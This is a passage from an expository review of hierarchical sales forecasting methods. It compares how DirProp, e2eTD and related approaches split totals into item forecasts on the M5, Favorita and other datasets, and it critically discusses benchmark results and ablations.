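Das and colleagues compared DirProp with two existing methods that produce coherent distributions. Hier-E2E, by Rangapuram and colleagues, is a neural network that forecasts all series together and then moves each simulated outcome to the nearest one that adds up. PERMBU, by Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman, forecasts a separate distribution for each series, rebuilds the dependence between them, and adjusts the means. Das and colleagues also compared DirProp with baselines that applied the methods in Nixtla's software library to ARIMA forecasts.

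The table shows the CRPS of DirProp and of the best method from the library, which was top-down with historical proportions on M5 and bottom-up on Favorita. The levels between the total and the items are categories and departments in M5, and product families and classes in Favorita.

| Level | M5: DirProp | M5: ARIMA, historical split | Favorita: DirProp | Favorita: ARIMA, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
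| Total | 0.0379 | 0.0599 | 0.0430 | 0.0563 |
| Upper groups | 0.0422 | 0.0643 | 0.0709 | 0.0697 |
| Lower groups | 0.0536 | 0.0713 | 0.1132 | 0.1119 |
| Items | 0.2543 | 0.2808 | 0.2446 | 0.3190 |
| Mean of levels | 0.0970 | 0.1191 | 0.1179 | 0.1392 |

DirProp's mean is 19% lower on M5 and 15% lower on Favorita. Hier-E2E scored 0.1586 on M5 and 0.1780 on Favorita, and PERMBU scored 0.1257 and 0.4541. PERMBU's Favorita result looks like a malfunction, since it scored 0.056 on the total and 0.83 on the product families. Das and colleagues report that its original code failed on that dataset, so they had to use another implementation.

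The mean of the M5 column overstates how much the predicted proportions help. The largest relative gain, 37%, is on the total, which involves no split, and the gain on items is only 9%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from a better root forecast. On Favorita, DirProp beat bottom-up by 23% on items but was no better for product families and classes.

Das and colleagues also compared DirProp's medians with single-number forecasts from FEDformer, a recent neural network. On M5 items, DirProp had a WAPE of 0.324. Splitting FEDformer's root forecast with the library's simple top-down method gave 0.344, only about 6% higher, even though that root forecast was less accurate than DirProp's (a WAPE of 0.059 against 0.040).

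On Favorita, DirProp's WAPE averaged 0.150 over the levels, compared with 0.156 for the best reconciled FEDformer forecast. The FEDformer forecast was more accurate for product classes, at 0.139 against DirProp's 0.151. DirProp's lead is therefore smaller for single-number forecasts than in CRPS, though the two comparisons use different baselines.

### Four smaller datasets

The remaining tests cover monthly Australian employment, freeway lane occupancy in the San Francisco Bay Area, daily views of Wikipedia articles, and Australian domestic tourism. Each has between 57 and a few hundred series. The figures after ± are standard errors over repeated training runs.

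| Dataset | DirProp | Hier-E2E | Best library method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.0250 ± 0.0015 | 0.0340 ± 0.0088 | 0.0346 |
| Traffic | 0.0526 ± 0.0028 | 0.0506 ± 0.0011 | 0.0757 |
| Wikipedia | 0.2706 ± 0.0048 | 0.2769 ± 0.0040 | 0.3631 |
| Tourism | 0.1407 | 0.1520 | 0.1474 |

Hier-E2E beat DirProp on traffic by less than one standard error. On Wikipedia views, DirProp beat Hier-E2E by only 2%, which is about as large as the combined standard error. The paper counts this as a win, but it is closer to a tie. DirProp was worse than Hier-E2E on the total number of views and better on individual articles.

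DirProp's lead on employment is more secure than it looks in the table. Hier-E2E's scores vary widely between runs, but DirProp also beats the best library method by several of its own standard errors.

The library's historical split, which divides a good ARIMA forecast in fixed proportions, was the best of its methods on traffic and Wikipedia as well as on M5, beating bottom-up and the more elaborate reconciliation methods.

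### The same total, split in two ways

These comparisons change both the root forecast and the proportions used to split it. To isolate the effect of the proportions, Das and colleagues kept DirProp's root forecast for Favorita and split it using historical proportions. In a separate test, they removed the attention layers from the network.

| Version | Mean CRPS on Favorita |
|---|---|
| DirProp | 0.1179 ± 0.0018 |
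| DirProp without attention | 0.1340 ± 0.0028 |
| DirProp's root forecast, historical proportions | 0.1436 ± 0.0010 |

The learned split has an 18% lower error than the historical one. Both have the same error on the total, so the reduction at the levels below it is slightly larger, at 19%.

Without attention, the network beats the historical split by only 7%, even though it still receives each child's recent proportions, the parent's sales and the calendar. Adding attention more than doubles the gain. Part of that increase may come from a better root forecast, because removing attention also cuts the parent's decoder off from the children's histories, and the published comparison does not hold the root forecast fixed for the version without attention.

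The 2022 version includes the same kind of test on more data. Its model, TDProb, predicted proportions with a recurrent network, which reads the history one day at a time, followed by attention. It took its root forecast from Prophet, a standard program for forecasting single series. Das and colleagues also split the Prophet forecast by historical proportions, and they ran DeepAR, a pooled neural network that forecasts each leaf directly and sums the results. Of the methods in these experiments, DeepAR is the most similar to the pooled item models that did well in M5, but the 2023 paper leaves it out.

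| Dataset | Score | Historical split | Learned split | DeepAR, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | Leaves | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.209 |
| | All levels | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| Favorita | Leaves | 0.224 | 0.148 | 0.174 |
| | All levels | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| Tourism by region and purpose | Leaves | 0.363 | 0.270 | 0.265 |
| Tourism, both hierarchies | All levels | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| Wikipedia | Leaves | 0.470 | 0.432 | 0.407 |
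| | All levels | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.364 |

With the same root forecast, the learned split had a lower mean error than the historical split by 21% on M5, 28% on Favorita and 24% on tourism. The reduction was 4% on employment and 3% on Wikipedia views, where the historical split was better at the level just below the total. The comparison can't be made on Traffic, because the two methods have different scores on the total and so cannot share a root forecast.

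The learned split was more accurate than DeepAR on every dataset when all levels were scored together, mainly because summing DeepAR's leaf forecasts gave poor totals. On the leaves alone, it was 5% better on M5 and 15% better on Favorita, but 2% worse on tourism and 6% worse on Wikipedia views. Predicting proportions therefore had no consistent advantage at the leaf level over predicting the leaves directly with a pooled model.

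Das and colleagues also replaced the root model for the Wikipedia data, Prophet, with a neural network called DeepSSM. This cut the error on the total by 41%, from 0.094 to 0.055, but cut the error on individual articles by only 2%, from 0.432 to 0.424.

### Better proportions or a better spread

CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution. With fixed historical proportions, the only spread in the lower-level forecasts comes from the root forecast, which is narrow. Part of the gain from a learned Dirichlet distribution could therefore come from modeling uncertainty in the proportions rather than from a better expected split.

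Suppose the bakery's total is certain to be 100 and cake sales are normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. A fixed split that forecasts 30 every day has an average CRPS of 8.0, which is its average absolute error. A forecast with the same mean and the correct spread scores 5.6, so the spread alone gives a 29% improvement, more than the 18% gain in the Favorita ablation.

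WAPE scores only point forecasts, so it helps separate the two effects. When errors are much larger than the forecast's spread, as they are for items under a fixed split, CRPS is a little below WAPE. The historical split's mean CRPS of 0.144 in the 2023 ablation therefore suggests a WAPE of 0.144 or somewhat more. The WAPE of DirProp's medians is 0.150. DirProp may therefore have been hardly better than the historical split at predicting the typical sales of each series, and most of its advantage may lie in the spread.

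The 2022 results are more favourable to learning. On Favorita items, the learned split had a WAPE of 0.202. The historical split had a CRPS of 0.224, so its WAPE was probably higher. If so, the learned split's medians were at least 10% more accurate. Its CRPS on the same items was 34% better, so a large part of that lead came from the spread of its forecasts.

A fairer baseline would estimate both the split and its spread from past data, for example by fitting a Dirichlet distribution to each family's past proportions. Neither version of the paper includes one. A shop that orders by the average needs only a better expected split, while one that sets safety stock also benefits from the spread.

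### A historical split that is worse than forecasting zero

In the ablation, splitting by historical proportions scored 0.1436 on Favorita, while the library's version of that split scored 0.4945 with ARIMA forecasts. At item level, the library's version scored 1.11, compared with 1 for forecasting zero for every item.

When the total is exact and the forecasts are single numbers, every misplaced unit counts twice, as a shortage for one item and an excess for another. An error of 1.11 thus means that over half of all units went to the wrong items. The ablation's version averaged 0.1436 over four levels and scored 0.043 on the total, so its item score was at most 0.53. In the 2022 tests, the historical split scored 0.224 on Favorita items.

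The FEDformer tests hint at the cause. With the library's top-down method, the root-mean-square error on Favorita items was 7.4 times average sales, compared with about 1.1 times for every other method. The absolute error rose much less, from 0.39 with bottom-up to 0.53 with top-down. A large squared error with a moderate absolute error suggests that a small number of items had enormous forecasts.

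Tourism has the same problem. The library's split scored 1.25 on the most detailed series and 0.42 on the four purposes of travel, while the historical split in the 2022 paper scored 0.36 and 0.11 on the same data and the same 12 test months. The four purpose series are large and steady, so two sensible averages of past data should not differ this much. The difference probably comes from how the library's rule was set up for two crossed hierarchies. The library's split by region scored 0.21 on the most detailed regional series, close to the 0.22 in the 2022 paper.

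Das and colleagues describe their own rule only as static historical fractions. The choice of window and the treatment of new and discontinued items could each change the result by more than the learned model's advantage, so a published claim that a network beats "the historical split" is of little use without the exact rule. On Favorita, the mean error differed by a factor of more than three between these two versions of the rule, though the root forecasts also differed.

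### Limits of the evidence

The length of the test period for M5 and Favorita is uncertain. The 2022 version used seven days. For DirProp, the preprint's appendix gives seven-day windows in its text but 35 days in its table of datasets, and the main text of the 2023 paper doesn't give a length for either dataset. PERMBU's mean error on M5 rose from 0.074 in the 2022 version to 0.126 in the later one, which would fit a longer test period but could also come from the different implementation.

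The length of the test window matters because a historical split loses accuracy as proportions drift, while a network that relies on recent proportions does best in the first few days. Whichever length is right, each dataset has only one test window. The standard errors in the tables measure only the variation between training runs scored on the same days, so the ranking could still change in another month, as it did in Ma and Fildes's tests.

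Das and colleagues used M5 data that end at day 1,913, eight weeks before the competition's test period ends, so their scores come from different days and a different hierarchy than the competition's.

Summing each item's sales over all stores also removes most of the sparsity. If sales are Poisson, an item that sells 0.25 units a day in each of ten stores has no sales on 78% of days in a single store, but on only 8% of days across all ten. So the results do not show how DirProp would perform on M5's 30,490 store-item series, where a good split is most useful.

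DirProp also needs a single tree, which the full M5 data do not form. Splitting sales down the product tree does not determine how they divide among stores. A retailer could put stores at the bottom of the tree, beneath each item, and sum the results to get store totals. But the model would then draw the split among stores separately for each item, so the simulated store totals would miss anything that affects a whole store, such as a closed road. Das and colleagues list hierarchies that are not trees as future work.

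The Dirichlet distribution describes proportions poorly at the level of a single store. If a family sells three units on a given day, each item's proportion must be a multiple of one third, and most are exactly zero. A Dirichlet draw never gives an item zero and might give it 0.04 of a unit. For this reason, Zambon and colleagues consider the Dirichlet a less natural fit for slow-selling products.

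## Splitting whole-number sales with historical distributions

Suppose a shop expects to sell 2 units tomorrow across 400 slow-selling products. A fixed equal split gives each product 0.005 units, and a Dirichlet draw, as in DirProp, gives each product some other fraction. Both can be right on average, but products sell only in whole units. If the shop does sell 2 units, either one product sells both or two products sell one each, which can happen in 80,200 ways.

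Rounding does not help, because all 400 forecasts round to zero while the total stays at 2. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023) gives a smaller example, in which two series are forecast at 0.4 each and their total at 0.8, and these round to 0, 0 and 1. To get whole numbers that add up, a forecaster can split each simulated total at random, using the proportions as probabilities.

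### Proportions as probabilities

Take two products, A and B, with independent Poisson sales that average 0.25 and 0.75 units a day. On one day they sell $n$ units between them. The chance that A sold $k$ of these is the chance of that particular pair of sales divided by the chance of the total. The exponential terms cancel, which leaves

$$P(A=k\mid A+B=n)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k},\qquad p=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75}=0.25.$$

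Given the total, A's sales follow a binomial distribution, as if each unit sold had a 25% chance of being A. That 25% is A's proportion of average sales. For a total of 2, A sells 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Only the relative size of the two averages matters, so a busy day that doubles both leaves the split unchanged.

Each unit sold goes independently to one of the 400 products, with probability $p_i$ for product $i$, so the products' sales follow a multinomial distribution. This gives each product a realistic spread even if the total is certain. If the shop sells exactly 100 units in a day, a product with a proportion of 0.25% sells nothing with probability $0.9975^{100}$, or about 78%. A Poisson item that averages 0.25 units a day has about the same probability of selling nothing.

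Uncertainty in the total also makes the products' sales positively correlated. If the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the random split gives any two such products a correlation of about 0.007. That is too small to detect in the products' own histories, but the correlations across all pairs account for three quarters of the variance of the total.

Real sales often come in clumps, for instance when one customer buys several units. Suppose A and B have the same averages as before but follow negative binomial distributions with variances twice their means. If the total is 2, A sells 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.66, 0.19 and 0.16, so it is more than twice as likely as before to sell both. This split follows a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. Drawing the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and then using them to assign the units one at a time produces samples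 from it and avoids DirProp's fractional sales.

*Splitting models for multivariate count data* (Fernique, Peyhardi and Durand, 2018) covers the general family of models that combine any count distribution for a total with a random split among the parts. The log-probability of the data is the sum of one term for the total and one for the split. If the two terms share no parameters, a statistician can fit them separately and still get the best fit for the whole model. Fitting five models of the total and five of the split, ten fits in all, gives 25 combinations to choose from.

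### Using past splits directly

Zhang and colleagues describe a simple way to split counts without assuming a Poisson or any other distribution. If two products each sell at most one unit, a total of 1 must be either (0, 1) or (1, 0). If (0, 1) happened on 40 past days and (1, 0) on 60, a 10% forecast probability for a total of 1 is split into 4% for (0, 1) and 6% for (1, 0).

They tested this on 665 small hierarchies from M5, each covering one slow-selling product in one state and its stores. No product sold more than four units a day in any store. They measured error with a Brier score that sums squared errors over every possible outcome. For sales in a single store, the random top-down split scored 0.2390, bottom-up scored 0.2397, Zhang and colleagues' trained reconciliation method scored 0.2383, and the plain frequencies of past sales scored 0.2382. The four scores differ by less than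 1%, leaving little room for sophisticated methods to improve the forecasts on series this sparse.

The counting approach does not extend to large families, which need a simpler description of the split. Four stores that each sell up to four units have 625 possible combinations of sales, and training the reconciliation method on one such hierarchy took 26 minutes. For 400 products, even a total of 2 has 80,200 possible splits, but M5 has only about 1,900 days of history.

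### One count distribution per item

Xueying Long and colleagues, at Monash University and the Indonesian online retailer Tokopedia, simplified the problem by treating each item separately. Their data cover 246,361 products from one department, where most series are more than 90% zeros. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* describes the method, which has four steps:

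1. Train a pooled model, such as boosted trees, on groups of similar products. One group might be all versions of the iPhone 11.
2. Forecast each group's average sales.
3. Multiply the forecast by each item's overall proportion over the whole training period.
4. Use the result as the mean of a Poisson or negative binomial distribution for the item.

A negative binomial distribution also needs a variance $v$, which the researchers take from the item's past sales. With forecast mean $m$, the parameters are $q=m/v$ and $r=mq/(1-q)$. For a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.5, the chance of no sale is 84%, compared with 78% for a Poisson distribution. The 99.5% quantile is four units instead of two, so the choice of distribution matters most for safety stock.

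The researchers compared this method with models trained directly on the items, using a sample of 17,926 products. They sorted the products by the sales pattern of their group, from smooth to intermittent. The models received only the last 100 days of sales, without prices or promotions. The table gives the WSPL for the 10th and 90th percentiles and the total training time.

| Method | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent | Training |
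|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on items | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 | 12 days |
| DeepAR on items | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 | 74 minutes |
| Linear regression on groups, then split | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 15 minutes |
| Boosted trees on groups, then split | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.214 | 0.180 | 23 minutes |
| Quantiles of the item's past sales | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 | – |

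The two top-down rows use negative binomial distributions for the items. Training boosted trees directly on items took far longer because it needs a separate model for each quantile and each of the 28 days ahead. Linear regression with a fixed split was 9% worse than these direct models on smooth products, 4% worse on lumpy ones and equally good on intermittent ones, where the data were sparsest. But the items' past quantiles were only 3% worse on intermittent products, so there was little for any method to learn.

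On Favorita, the researchers forecast each item's total over all stores and split it among the stores. Linear regression with Poisson items scored 0.275 (lower is better), past quantiles scored 0.300, and boosted trees scored between 0.290 and 0.303. Linear models may lose this advantage when prices and promotions are available, since trees handle such inputs well.

Every Poisson version of the method would have placed in the top 50 of the 892 teams in the M5 Uncertainty competition when ranked on single items in single stores. Two linear models trained directly on store-level items ranked higher, but took 26 and 67 minutes to train instead of about three. The negative binomial versions did worse than the Poisson ones, which the researchers attribute to the variance. For example, if an item averaged four sales a day for three years and one a day for the next two, with Poisson sales throughout,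 its variance over the five years is about 5 but its current variance is 1. A forecast that uses the five-year variance is therefore far too wide.

Long and colleagues describe their forecasts as consistent within the hierarchy. The averages are consistent, since the proportions sum to one, but the distributions are not, because nothing connects one item's outcome to another's. Adding independent draws for 400 items removes the items' shared movement, so the total looks much more predictable than it is.

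Summed item forecasts can also have the wrong average. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, found this in weekly syphilis cases in the United States. Adding up independent state forecasts gave an error for the national count five times that of an established reconciliation method. Reweighting the summed distribution so that its mean matched a direct national forecast reduced the error to 4% above that method's. Comiskey's method works upwards from the state forecasts without changing them.

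### Splitting through a binary tree

Zambon and colleagues split simulated totals instead of averages, which preserves the dependence between items. In their method, e2eTD (end-to-end top-down), they first choose a small set of aggregate series to forecast. For M5 these are the 154 series from the national total down to each department in each store, or 0.36% of the hierarchy. For Favorita they are 848 series, or 0.28%.

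Exponential smoothing forecasts each of these series separately. The M5 models also use holidays and SNAP days, and the Favorita models use promotions, holidays and paydays. Another input is the number of items in each aggregate that have been introduced, to help separate growth in the product range from growth in demand.

The researchers then reconcile the aggregate forecasts, assuming normally distributed errors, and draw simulated sales for the lowest of the chosen levels. In M5 this level has 70 series, one for each department in each store. They round each draw to a whole number and replace negative values with zero.

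One of the 70 series covers the 416 items of the Hobbies 1 department in one store. e2eTD divides the items into two groups of 208 and splits the simulated total between them. It then splits each group's total between two groups of 104, and continues until every group is a single item. Each split has only two parts, so a total of 2 has three possible outcomes, compared with tens of thousands if it were split among all 416 items at once. Simulating one day for all of M5 takes 30,420 such splits.

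Suppose the groups at one split are L and R, and the total to divide is $z$. If $\pi(j,k)$ is the probability, estimated from past sales, that L sells $j$ units and R sells $k$ on the same day, then L receives $j$ units with probability

$$p_j=\frac{\pi(j,\,z-j)}{\sum_{k=0}^{z}\pi(k,\,z-k)}.$$

For independent Poisson groups this is the binomial split from the start of this section.

The expected split can also change with the size of the total. Suppose two items each average 2 units a day, independently of each other. The steadier item's sales follow a Poisson distribution, and the more erratic item's sales follow a negative binomial distribution with a variance of 10. Both have a historical proportion of 50%. If the total is 2, the steadier item's expected proportion is 79%, because the erratic item often sells nothing. If the total is 10, the steadier item's expected proportion is 27%,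 because such a high total is more likely to come from a jump in the erratic item's sales.

This formula improves on a fixed proportion when items vary independently. But if a sunny Saturday raises sales of everything, the formula still assigns most of the extra units to the erratic item. Simulated Christmas days, for example, could therefore overstate sales of erratic items and understate sales of steady ones.

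### Estimating the joint distributions

Each joint distribution consists of a distribution for each group's sales and a description of how the groups' sales move together. For each group, e2eTD uses a Poisson distribution if the variance of past sales is no greater than the mean, and a negative binomial distribution otherwise. The weight given to past days halves with every 28 days of age.

With this half-life, the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average over 81 days, and the data are 40 days old on average. The table shows the typical error of the estimated proportion, from noise and old data combined, when this half-life is used for the earlier slow and fast items. The slow item sells 0.25 units a day and the fast item sells 10, and both proportions have fallen by a fifth over a year.

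| Item | Last four weeks | Last year | 28-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38% | 16% | 22% |
| Fast | 6% | 13% | 4% |

The half-life suits the fast item and is a compromise for the slow one. Proportions for new products adjust faster than with a yearly average, but not immediately. The bakery's muffins, which launched a month ago and have made up 10% of sales since, would get a weighted proportion of 5.2%, compared with 0.83% from an average over the last 12 months.

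e2eTD connects the two groups with a Plackett copula. A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one, and the Plackett copula has a single parameter $\theta$. The groups' sales are independent when $\theta$ is 1, tend to rise and fall together when it is larger, and tend to move in opposite directions when it is smaller. e2eTD sets $\theta$ from the rank correlation of past sales.

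The dependence between groups' sales affects how much the split varies around its average. Suppose two groups each average 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and their total turns out to be 100. If the groups' sales are independent and roughly normal, each group's sales given that total have a standard deviation of about 7.1. With a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 5, because groups that move together tend to split a total more evenly.

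The last step sums the simulated item sales to every level, so the totals are consistent within each simulated day, even in M5's crossed hierarchy. All 70 departments use the same numbering of simulated days, so a busy day for one store's food departments is also a busy day for the departments whose sales tend to rise and fall with theirs.

An earlier method, top-down conditioning, also splits simulated totals. Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series* for hierarchies with smooth totals and sparse items. It needs a forecast for every item and treats the items as independent. For 400 independent Poisson items that each sell an average of 0.25 units a day, a total of 150 is five standard deviations above the mean, so the item forecasts give almost no information on how to divide it. The method's software failed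 on both M5 and Favorita.

### Results on M5 and Favorita

Zambon and colleagues compared e2eTD with five other methods on the last 28 days of each dataset. The table gives the WSPL of four of them. HINT is a neural network that forecasts the whole hierarchy with a mixture of Poisson distributions, using the same inputs as e2eTD's aggregate models. The methods in the last two columns take quantiles directly from each series' past sales.

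| Level | e2eTD | Long's method, adapted | HINT | Past sales, by weekday | Past sales, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5: total | 0.074 | 0.122 | 0.268 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| M5: department in one store | 0.171 | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.465 |
| M5: item, all stores | 0.323 | 0.386 | 0.312 | 0.429 | 0.438 |
| M5: item in one store | 0.272 | 0.306 | 0.289 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| M5: mean of 12 levels | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.283 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
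| Favorita: total | 0.112 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.159 |
| Favorita: item, all stores | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.292 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| Favorita: item in one store | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.504 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Favorita: mean of 16 levels | 0.183 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.196 | 0.215 |

The fifth competitor, a reconciled forecast that repeats last week's sales, had means of 0.300 on M5 and 0.251 on Favorita.

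The M5 mean is a poor measure of the split, because e2eTD forecasts nine of the 12 levels directly. On the three item levels, which depend on the split, e2eTD averages 0.294 and HINT 0.296. So on M5, splitting by historical distributions was about as accurate for items as a neural network, and e2eTD was much more accurate for the aggregates. On Favorita, HINT came last. Zambon and colleagues suggest that 227 days of training data were too few for a network covering so many series.

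The comparison with Long's method is less direct because Zambon and colleagues adapted it. The original uses pooled models and forecasts only the items. They replaced the pooled models with their own exponential smoothing and added up independent draws to get the higher levels. Adding independent draws partly explains the adapted method's poor totals on M5. The adaptation matters less for single items in single stores, where e2eTD's error was 11% lower on M5 and 5% lower on Favorita.

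Shops use high quantiles to set safety stock. For single items on M5, e2eTD's loss at the 97.5% quantile was 0.126, against 0.143 for HINT and 0.158 for both Long's method and forecasts from past sales. On Favorita, e2eTD's loss at that quantile was 0.213, against 0.224 for forecasts from past sales. At the 99.5% quantile, those forecasts were slightly better than e2eTD, at 0.125 against 0.128. A 28-day half-life leaves few effective observations of rare events, which may explain why e2eTD loses its advantage there.

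With these scores, e2eTD would have placed 11th of 892 teams in the M5 Uncertainty competition, and seventh among the top 50 on single items in single stores. The competitors submitted forecasts before anyone knew the test sales, whereas Zambon and colleagues worked on data that had been public for years. These rankings also come from a single 28-day period, and Ma and Fildes found that M5 rankings can change from one such period to the next.

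### What the ablations isolate

Zambon and colleagues also changed one part of e2eTD at a time. The table shows how much each change raised the WSPL, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Change | M5: item in one store | M5: mean | Favorita: item in one store | Favorita: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups instead of a copula | +0.4% | −0.6% | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| No reconciliation of the aggregates | +0.6% | +8.8% | +0.3% | +7.3% |
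| Fewer aggregate series | +0.3% | +2.8% | 0.0% | +0.9% |
| No holidays, promotions or other inputs | +0.7% | +18.3% | +0.1% | +0.7% |
| ARIMA instead of exponential smoothing | +0.1% | +1.7% | 0.0% | +1.7% |

Changes to the aggregate forecasts barely affect single items. Removing holidays and SNAP days raises the mean error on M5 by 18% but the item error by less than 1%. Better totals therefore could not have produced e2eTD's 11% lead over Long's method on M5 items, and neither could the copula. The fading weights are a plausible cause, but this cannot be confirmed from the experiment because no variant changes the half-life or replaces the random split with fixed proportions.

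The aggregate models in e2eTD receive promotion data, but the split does not, so the method spreads a promotion's extra sales over all items, much as a fixed split does. This may be why promotions and the other inputs improved the item forecasts on Favorita by only 0.1%.

### Running times

On a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, e2eTD took a median of 4.5 minutes on M5 and 17 minutes on Favorita. The adapted form of Long's method took 6 and 30 minutes, including the time to simulate and add up the items. HINT took 2 and 4 minutes, but it was the only method trained on a graphics processor.

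On M5, fitting the aggregate models took about 70% of the time and the splitting took 52 seconds. On Favorita, with five times as many items and a much shorter history, the splitting took over ten minutes and the aggregate forecasts took less than two.

The splitting is fast because most totals near the bottom of the tree are small. If 10,000 simulated totals for a pair of items are all 0, 1 or 2, the program works out the split probabilities only three times. It also reuses the same joint distributions for all 28 forecast days. This saves time, but it makes an item's expected proportion of a given total the same on a Saturday as on a Tuesday. The program splits each day separately, so, like DirProp, it would understate the uncertainty of an item's weekly sales.

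### No comparison yet with predicted proportions

Zambon and colleagues did not run DirProp. They limited the comparison to methods that can handle hundreds of thousands of series on a laptop, and noted that Das and colleagues had tested DirProp only on reduced versions of the two datasets. HINT's short running time shows that some neural networks meet that limit. A more serious obstacle is that DirProp needs a single tree, and neither full dataset forms one. The published scores don't show which method is better, because the two papers use different error measures and different series.

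All of e2eTD's proportions come from past sales. Zambon and colleagues propose extending the method by letting the proportions follow trends and seasons, and by using forecast proportions for items whose own history carries a strong signal. They leave open how to choose those items.

The bakery's cake promotion shows how forecast proportions could work with counts. The base forecasts for the promotion Saturday were 60 loaves, 60 cakes and 10 jars, and the total was 120. If these forecasts are the means of independent Poisson distributions, each unit sold is a cake with probability 60/130, or 46%. The forecast for cakes is then 55.4, the same as with ordinary forecast proportions, but it now has a standard deviation of 5.5. The bakery sold 60 cakes, which is less than one standard deviation from the forecast. With the historical proportion of 30%, the forecast is 36 cakes with a standard deviation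 of 5.0, and actual sales are nearly five standard deviations away.
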